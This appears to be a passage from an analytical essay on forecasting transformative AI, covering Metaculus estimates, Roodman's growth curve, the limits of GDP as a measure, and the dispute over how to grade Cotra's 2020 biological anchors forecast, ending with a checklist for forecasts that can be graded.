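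If *c* is below 50%, explosive growth has no median date, however soon the capability arrives. For the superforecasters in the XPT, dividing 3.75% by 13% gives a *c* of about 29%, assuming explosive growth requires AGI. More time after 2070 might raise this figure. But someone whose *c* is below 50% could learn that AGI will arrive next year and still think TAI in the growth sense will probably never come. The formula for converting extra orders of magnitude of compute into years doesn't capture this, because it assumes enough compute always produces the event.

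Erdil's forecasts were closer together. He thought it would take about 30 years for AI to be able to do any job that people could in principle do remotely, and five more years for growth to reach 5%. He had shortened his forecast for remote work from 40 years in November 2023, and the evidence that impressed him most was the revenue of AI companies. In 2023 he had thought the leading companies might take ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year, but by 2025 he expected them to get there in 2028 or 2029. He gave much less weight to AI's rapid progress in mathematics and competitive programming.

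Both men thought most of AI's economic value would come from doing ordinary work across the economy, not from a few brilliant artificial scientists. Erdil therefore considered skills such as carrying out a plan and adapting it to changing circumstances more important than mathematics, and he saw slower progress on them than on mathematics. Someone forecasting growth may therefore have good reasons to react less to an impressive benchmark result than someone forecasting AGI.

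### Metaculus and the gap after AGI

*How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), a question on the online forecasting platform Metaculus, concerns the gap between AGI and the first year in which world GDP is 25% higher than in any previous year. In July 2026, 69 forecasters put the answer at 3.35 years. The title doesn't make clear which event comes first, but the figure almost certainly means that growth follows AGI, since forecasters on the site expect AGI much sooner than explosive growth.

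The estimate was nearly the same in October 2025, at 3.36 years, with the middle half of the probability between −1.6 and 13.7 years. So the forecasters saw at least a one-in-four chance that growth would reach 25% before AGI, presumably because weaker AI might be enough to cause it.

Three or four years is a short gap. But other questions on the site imply a much longer one:

| Event | Metaculus estimate | When forecasters gave it |
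|---|---|---|
| First general AI system | November 2030 | Mid-2026 |
| Ten-year average of GWP growth exceeds 6% | December 2052 | Mid-2025 |
| World GDP is more than 30% above any previous year | January 2055 | October 2025 |
| World output doubles within four years, before 2050 | 43% chance | October 2025 |
| World growth rate five years after AGI | 7.4% a year | Mid-2026 |

The first and third rows are 24 years apart. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance that growth would reach 30% in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. If *c* is 58%, the capability has to be 86% likely before the probability of such growth reaches 50%. Metaculus' forecast for general AI doesn't reach even 75% until October 2036. This explains part of the 24-year difference, but the answers are still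 inconsistent. The direct question about the gap implies a 75% chance of 25% growth within 13.7 years of AGI, while the 58% figure implies considerably more doubt about 30% growth within 15 years.

Different people answered these questions, which probably explains much of the inconsistency. About 1,900 forecasters gave a date for general AI, but only 35 gave a growth rate for five years after it. Forecasts are inconsistent even between two Metaculus questions about the same event, 30% growth in GWP. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet against such growth. In December 2024, forecasts on *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* implied about a 16% chance that GWP would rise 30% above its previous peak in some year before 2043. By October 2025, forecasts on the other question gave a 25% chance by the end of 2035.

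The estimate in Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) is only about two years earlier than the one for 30% growth in a single year. These thresholds are closer than they look, because nine years of growth at 3% and one at 30% average 5.4% a year. The similar dates suggest that forecasters expect either growth close to today's rate or a sudden jump, rather than decades of growth at 8 or 10%. If so, the choice between moderate growth thresholds matters little.

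### Roodman's growth curve

David Roodman's 2020 model of GWP, which he described in a post for Open Philanthropy, is based on estimates of output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Over that period, the world economy tended to grow faster as it became larger. Roodman fitted a curve in which the growth rate rises with output, and added randomness to represent events such as the Black Death. The model does not include an estimate of AI capability.

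Growth like this reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's median for that date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. He did not believe that output could become infinite, and he called the result a paradox.

On the curve without randomness, GWP reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten years before the end, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, one year before it. Cutting the remaining time by a factor of ten therefore multiplies output by about 61, which is 10^1.79. In quadrillions of 1990 dollars, output in year *t* is roughly

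$$Y(t) = \frac{30.7}{(2047-t)^{1.79}}$$

The date on which growth crosses any threshold follows from this equation. If *g* is the required growth over the next year, the number of years left before 2047 is

$$n = \frac{1}{1-(1+g)^{-1/1.79}}$$

| Growth threshold | Year in which the curve reaches it |
|---|---|
| 6% | 2016 |
| 10% | 2028 |
| 15% | 2034 |
| 20% | 2037 |
| 30% | 2040 |
| 100% | 2044 |

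In this forecast, the definition fully determines the date. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% makes the date three years later, whereas in Cotra's model it would probably not have changed any of the inputs. But the curve can't give a date for AGI or any other capability, because GWP is its only variable.

Kokotajlo's *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* uses the model to estimate when TAI will arrive. He measured Roodman's graph with a ruler and found that GWP doubles between about 2037 and 2040 on the median path. Cotra had said that the economy would more than double within four years of TAI, so he read the graph as putting TAI around 2037. Applying her four-year test literally to the equation gives about 2035. Neither date accounts for the time the software would take to spread. If that took five years, the software would have to exist by the early 2030s to produce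 this growth on time.

Kokotajlo still thought Cotra's model was the better guide to TAI, because it used more relevant information. He considered the curve useful mainly as a reply to people who say such an acceleration would be unprecedented. That seems right. The curve fits 12,000 years of history in which growth sped up, but that fit does not show that growth will keep speeding up.

The curve's recent record is poor. With data up to 1970, the model predicts infinite output in 2010, with data up to 1990 in 2022, and with data up to 2019 in 2047. In Roodman's own tests, growth in the 19th century was faster than the model predicted from earlier history, and growth since 1990 has been slower. An older forecast of the same type has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become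 infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Roodman's equation implies growth of about 9% for 2026, roughly three times the IMF's forecast, so refitting it to current data would probably give a later date. Kokotajlo advised pushing the 2037 estimate back significantly and treating it as much less certain. He also warned that the world could enter a period of faster growth at any moment, and that AI could be the cause.

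## Measuring the growth and grading the forecast

If AI made the world economy grow ten times faster, someone grading the forecast would look for the acceleration in the national accounts. Those accounts work well enough when growth is 3% and people buy much the same things each year. They are less reliable in the economy Cotra's definition describes, where some prices would collapse and much of what people bought would be new kinds of goods and services.

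### How much one industry can add

Real growth is an average of the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by how much people spend on it:

$$g = \sum_i \sigma_i g_i$$

Here *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the share of spending that goes to good *i*, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the growth in its quantity. For example, if a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth (Trammell 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*).

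An industry whose output doubles every year therefore adds 10 percentage points to growth if it receives 10% of spending, but only 1 point if it receives 1%. The table assumes that everything else grows at 3%.

| Share of spending on the doubling industry | Points it adds | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 12.7% |
| 17.5% | 17.5 | 20.0% |
| 30% | 30 | 32.1% |

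An AI industry that doubled every year would have to account for more than a sixth of all spending to raise growth to Cotra's threshold by itself.

The industry would also have to keep that share. If its price halves whenever its output doubles, spending on it stays the same. But if its output doubles each year while its price falls by three quarters, spending on it halves each year. Suppose it starts with 10% of all spending, and spending on everything else is constant. It then adds 10 percentage points to GWP growth in the first year, 5.3 in the second and 2.7 in the third, and all its later doublings bring the total to only about 21 points. AI that did the world's translation for almost nothing would be a tiny part of GWP, no matter how much it translated.

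### Which year's prices to use

A judge also has to decide which prices to use as weights. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, imagines an economy that produces only apples and brass. Both cost $1 a unit, and people buy three units of each. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of brass but still only three of apples.

| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Growth |
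|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $6.00 | $18.00 | 200% |
| New prices | $3.30 | $4.50 | 36% |
| Geometric mean of the two results (the Fisher index) | | | 102% |

At the new prices, brass is so cheap that making five times as much of it barely raises real GDP. Wentworth concludes that real GDP, which statisticians usually calculate at recent prices, mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, although the price of a transistor has fallen roughly a trillionfold. He thinks real GDP could look just as smooth after a sudden jump in AI, because statisticians would be using prices from after the jump.

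That claim is too strong for most official figures. The United States switched from fixed prices to *chaining* in 1996, and nearly all rich countries now use it. Statisticians calculate growth between each pair of consecutive years using those years' prices, then multiply the results. So a product whose price is falling fast still counts heavily while it is expensive. Wentworth accepts that under chaining, dramatic growth in one industry raises GDP growth for a few years before the industry's weight shrinks.

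One reply to his post argues that real GDP works well over short periods, when prices show how much people value a little more of each good, but can't measure how much life has improved since 1960. This limitation is mostly not a problem for grading Cotra's forecast, because her threshold is an annual growth rate that implies a doubling within four years. The choice of method can still matter, though. *Measuring Aggregate Economic Activity*, by Valentinyi, Duernecker and Herrendorf, shows that several popular measures give considerably different growth rates for the postwar United States, even though growth there was not explosive.

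A new product's effect on GDP also depends on its initial price. The commenter maximkazhenkov imagined a pill that gives people 30 more years of healthy life. If the pill starts out very expensive and slowly gets cheaper, GDP rises a lot. If it is almost free from the start, it adds little to GDP and might even reduce it, because much of the healthcare industry would collapse. The commenter concluded that GDP growth has a slow takeoff "built in as an assumption".

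### How new goods can slow measured growth

Better statistics could fix some of these problems. For example, statisticians could ask people how much they would pay for a free product. Trammell argues that a deeper problem would remain even with perfect measurement.

Real GDP is a consistent measure of prosperity if everyone has the same preferences and spends their money in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. But rich people spend a smaller share on food. As people get richer, they also shift their spending to goods that did not exist before, which can reduce growth while making everyone better off.

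Trammell's example starts with an economy that produces only food, and 5% more of it each year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People still have all the food they would have had, plus music. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on music. When that share reaches half, real GDP growth is 3%, and it eventually approaches 1%. If the quartets then disappeared, real GDP would fall, and it would be lower than in an economy that had never had music, even though both produced the same amount of food.

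He also describes a model in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited. Something like this has already happened to old books, since anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like. People spend their money instead on new books, which are still scarce. In the model, production of one good after another becomes infinite, yet GDP growth never changes.

Conversely, Horii (2024) shows in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that if new goods keep arriving at a constant rate, measured GDP can keep growing even though the quantity, quality and variety of goods do not grow exponentially. So steady growth in the statistics can occur with or without an explosion in what people can make.

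Trammell does not think new goods will necessarily keep growth low. Robots that could build more robots might multiply extremely fast, and he notes that some octopuses can reproduce 250,000-fold in a year. If everything is automated, he considers peak growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's a natural central case. But his middle 50% range runs from one order of magnitude to twelve, and he sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or "the human touch", permanently holds growth below the bottom of that range. Combining these gives

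$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

as the probability that growth never rises by more than a factor of ten. Cotra's threshold is a factor of ten. Trammell thinks full automation will probably happen, and still gives only about even odds that measured growth will ever go above her threshold.

He adds that a government could raise the growth rate by banning people from renting out beaches or historical artefacts, because spending would move to things that robots can make more of. The forecast would then come true even though the ban had made people worse off.

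### Whose output counts

Korinek reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, he says his first reaction was to ask "growth in what?" GWP counts what people consume and what they invest to produce more for people. An AI system's electricity and maintenance are consumption from its own point of view, but the accounts treat them as *intermediate goods*, like the flour in a loaf of bread, and don't count them separately.

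Korinek compares this to two islands that trade with each other. People on one island sell oil to the AIs on the other and get wonderful services in return, but these services are a small part of what they consume. They also pay more for energy each year, because the AIs use it too. Human GDP grows modestly while AI GDP almost doubles each year. Korinek has called an AI takeoff with a stagnating human economy one of his central scenarios.

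The table adds numbers to his analogy. It assumes that the AI island starts at a tenth the size of the human one and doubles each year, and that prices stay constant.

| Year | Human island | AI island | Growth, human island only | Growth, both islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | | |
| 1 | 103 | 20 | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 106 | 40 | 3% | 19% |
| 3 | 109 | 80 | 3% | 30% |

Growth crosses Cotra's threshold in the third year if GWP includes both islands, and never does if it includes only people.

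The accounts would include more of this than the analogy suggests. A new data centre counts as investment, as Korinek acknowledges, so an AI economy that grew by building data centres would raise GWP. Human GDP would stagnate only if most of what the AIs produced were intermediate goods, or if statisticians left out AI-owned businesses. Nobody has yet had to decide whether an AI can be a final consumer, and Cotra's definition does not settle the question.

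Statisticians already have trouble recording the AI industry's output. Juniewicz, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, estimate that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028, nearly as large as the 2.3% growth the IMF expects for the whole US economy this year. An error of that size could hide the start of an acceleration, though not growth of 20%.

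### Ordinary growth and extraordinary AI

In October 2026, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and 3.4% for 2027, as Hou Xintong (2026) reported for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Growth would have to rise more than sixfold to reach the bottom of Cotra's range.

AI improved a great deal over the same period. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI systems could do tasks that take people hours, and could nearly do ones that take a day. By late 2026, they could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone who judged AI progress by GWP would have missed this improvement and seen only a slightly worse year than the one before.

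The IMF blamed much of the slowdown on conflict in the Middle East and higher energy prices. It thought AI was helping growth, mainly through companies' heavy spending on chips and data centres. According to Hou, the IMF was still waiting to see whether that spending would raise productivity. This matters to anyone judging the forecast, because building data centres raises GWP even if nobody finds a use for them.

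None of this shows whether AI is already transformative by Cotra's definition, because the deployment clause makes the answer depend on how fast the economy would grow if people used AI everywhere they profitably could. No statistical agency publishes that number. A judge could only estimate it from places where people already use AI heavily, and then guess how far the result applies elsewhere.

Software engineering shows how uncertain this is. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI was making engineers about twice as fast. If full use did the same for every worker within four years, and capital kept pace, output would double in that time and today's AI would already pass Cotra's four-year test. That is almost certainly wrong, since coding is one of the things AI does best and much of the world's work is physical. If full use made the average worker only 20% more productive, it would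 add less than 5 percentage points to annual growth over the same four years. The judge would have to rely on judgement to choose between these figures, because the IMF's 3.1% would be the same in either case.

Fast growth would be more informative than slow growth about whether TAI has arrived. If GWP grew by 25% a year and AI was clearly the reason, some AI must have met the threshold. If GWP is still growing at 3% in 2050, the cause could be that AI is too weak to count as TAI, or that very powerful AI is strictly regulated, so slow growth alone would not rule out TAI's arrival.

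### The dispute over the 2020 forecast

In December 2025, Yudkowsky used Cotra's report as his main example of Open Philanthropy's "bad AI timelines". He said its median estimate put AGI 30 years away, and later in the discussion he called such estimates "facially absurd and wrong". The commenter titotal answered that nobody could know yet whether the timelines were bad, because AGI had not arrived.

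In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett argued that 2050 was still a reasonable median date for growth of 20 to 30% a year. Two months later, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander graded the report as a forecast of AGI. He praised most of Cotra's premises but found her conclusion "twenty years too late", mainly because she had underestimated algorithmic progress.

Alexander and Barnett both grade Cotra's forecast against other forecasts, not against an outcome. Alexander's twenty years is the gap between Cotra's date and the dates informed people now expect, which he says range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Barnett defends the forecast by comparing it with his own. This is reasonable while the outcome is unknown, but it measures agreement with current opinion, which could also be wrong.

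The same applies to a forecast that people have praised. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord recalled a 2017 exercise in which eight people, many of them well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, plotted their probabilities for AGI. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. Ord thinks the results have "held up well". They look better today than 2050 does, but 2034 is still eight years away.

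Yudkowsky also complained about influence. Cotra's report carried a notice that it was a work in progress and not Open Philanthropy's institutional view. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered people around the organisation generally expecting AI sooner than the report's forecast. Yudkowsky said tolerating dissent was not enough, and asked whether anyone who disagreed had controlled substantial funding.

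The early part of Cotra's distribution may have mattered more for that funding than the median. She told Filan that the main question for Open Philanthropy was whether TAI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, the organisation could support specific work with existing researchers and companies. If TAI was at least 30 years away, slower projects would look better, such as working with high school students. By that standard, a judge should grade the early part of the distribution. Yudkowsky gives it no credit either. He compares a 10% chance by 2036 to telling the passengers of a sinking ship that it might go down as early as next week.

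### What Cotra put a date on

Cotra's calculation gives the year in which the compute to train a transformative model becomes affordable, so it dates neither measured growth nor AGI.

Alexander's reading is the looser of the two. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model did not have to be AGI, and the model also had to be cheap enough to use widely at a profit. But the virtual worker behind her compute estimate is close to what many people mean by AGI, so it is understandable to treat transformative AI and AGI as roughly the same. If AI that can do any remote job cheaply arrives in 2030, it would be hard to defend the 2050 forecast on the grounds that the report did not use the term "AGI."

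Barnett is right about the definition, but this helps Cotra less than it first appears to. Barnett's median of about 2045 matches his earlier forecast for actual growth of 30%. Cotra's definition only requires AI that could cause such growth, which he had expected between about 2035 and 2040. By his figures, her median might be 10 to 15 years late. The error could be smaller, because he doubts that very capable AI would bring such growth even if it were fully deployed.

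There is a bigger problem with using the growth definition to defend the report. Changing the label on the result doesn't change the calculation. At the pace of effective compute that Alexander reports, 10.7-fold a year, one can start from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and see when developers reach each of Cotra's median requirements:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
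| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2037 |

Adding up the weights gives a median of about 2031. This is rough, since each anchor covers a wide range of requirements and growth might slow in the 2030s. But it is a date for the event Cotra defined, and it is about twenty years earlier than hers. Someone who still expects that event around 2050 must think it needs far more compute than she estimated, that compute growth will slow sharply, or that compute alone won't be enough. Barnett's date may be right, but the report's method no longer supports it.

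The table also shows which parts of the forecast can be checked early. Developers passed the lifetime anchor's median around 2025, and neither Barnett nor Alexander thinks AI was transformative by then. That supports Cotra's decision to give this anchor a weight of only 5%. The short-horizon anchor should be testable in a similar way within about two years. If developers pass the medium-horizon requirement in the early 2030s and AI is still no better than a useful assistant, her compute estimates will have been too low, and her late date may be more accurate than her critics think.

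Some of the report's defenders never treated the median as the main result. In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out to him but still found the method useful. If the forecast was meant to give bounds, a judge should ask how surprising the true date is under the whole distribution.

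Cotra's report gave TAI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. If it does arrive by then, a rival forecast of 50% will have assigned five times as much probability to the outcome. If it doesn't, Cotra's forecast will have assigned 1.8 times as much as the rival's. An arrival by 2031 would therefore count heavily against her forecast, but a single date at the edge of a distribution can't prove that the distribution was unreasonable. Six years of measured inputs are better evidence, and they already show that her figure for algorithmic progress was much too low.

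### A checklist for a forecast that can be graded

Most of this dispute was avoidable. A forecaster who wants a clear grade should do the following before publishing:

1. Say whether the date is for a capability, for growth that the capability could cause, or for growth that statisticians will have recorded. It is better to give all three dates than to let readers choose.
2. Name the statistic, its publisher, the way it weights countries and prices, and which revision will count. An example is the IMF's headline figure for world growth, as it stands two years after the year in question.
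3. Require output to exceed its *previous peak* by the stated percentage. Otherwise a slump of 17% followed by a full recovery would count as 20% growth.
4. Replace anything that nobody can observe. No company will actually choose between its engineers and its AI, as Lifland and colleagues imagine in their test for automated coding, but a forecaster can name a survey that asks the question. If no substitute is good enough, name the people who will judge and the date on which they will do it.
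5. Decide the awkward cases in advance, such as profitable uses that are illegal, output that only AI systems consume, and growth that AI and cheap energy caused together.
6. Give probabilities for several years and a probability that the event never happens, as well as a median.
7. Publish separate forecasts for the inputs, with dates. Cotra did this for spending and the price of compute, which is why people could find her mistake within six years.
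8. Check that the precise version is still worth forecasting. In the discussion of *Broad timelines*, an essay about how uncertain people should be, its author warns that a "measurable and uncontroversial" milestone may not be the best one. A threshold of all remote jobs, for instance, might never be met because the law reserves 1% of them for people, and that 1% would tell us almost nothing about how powerful AI had become.
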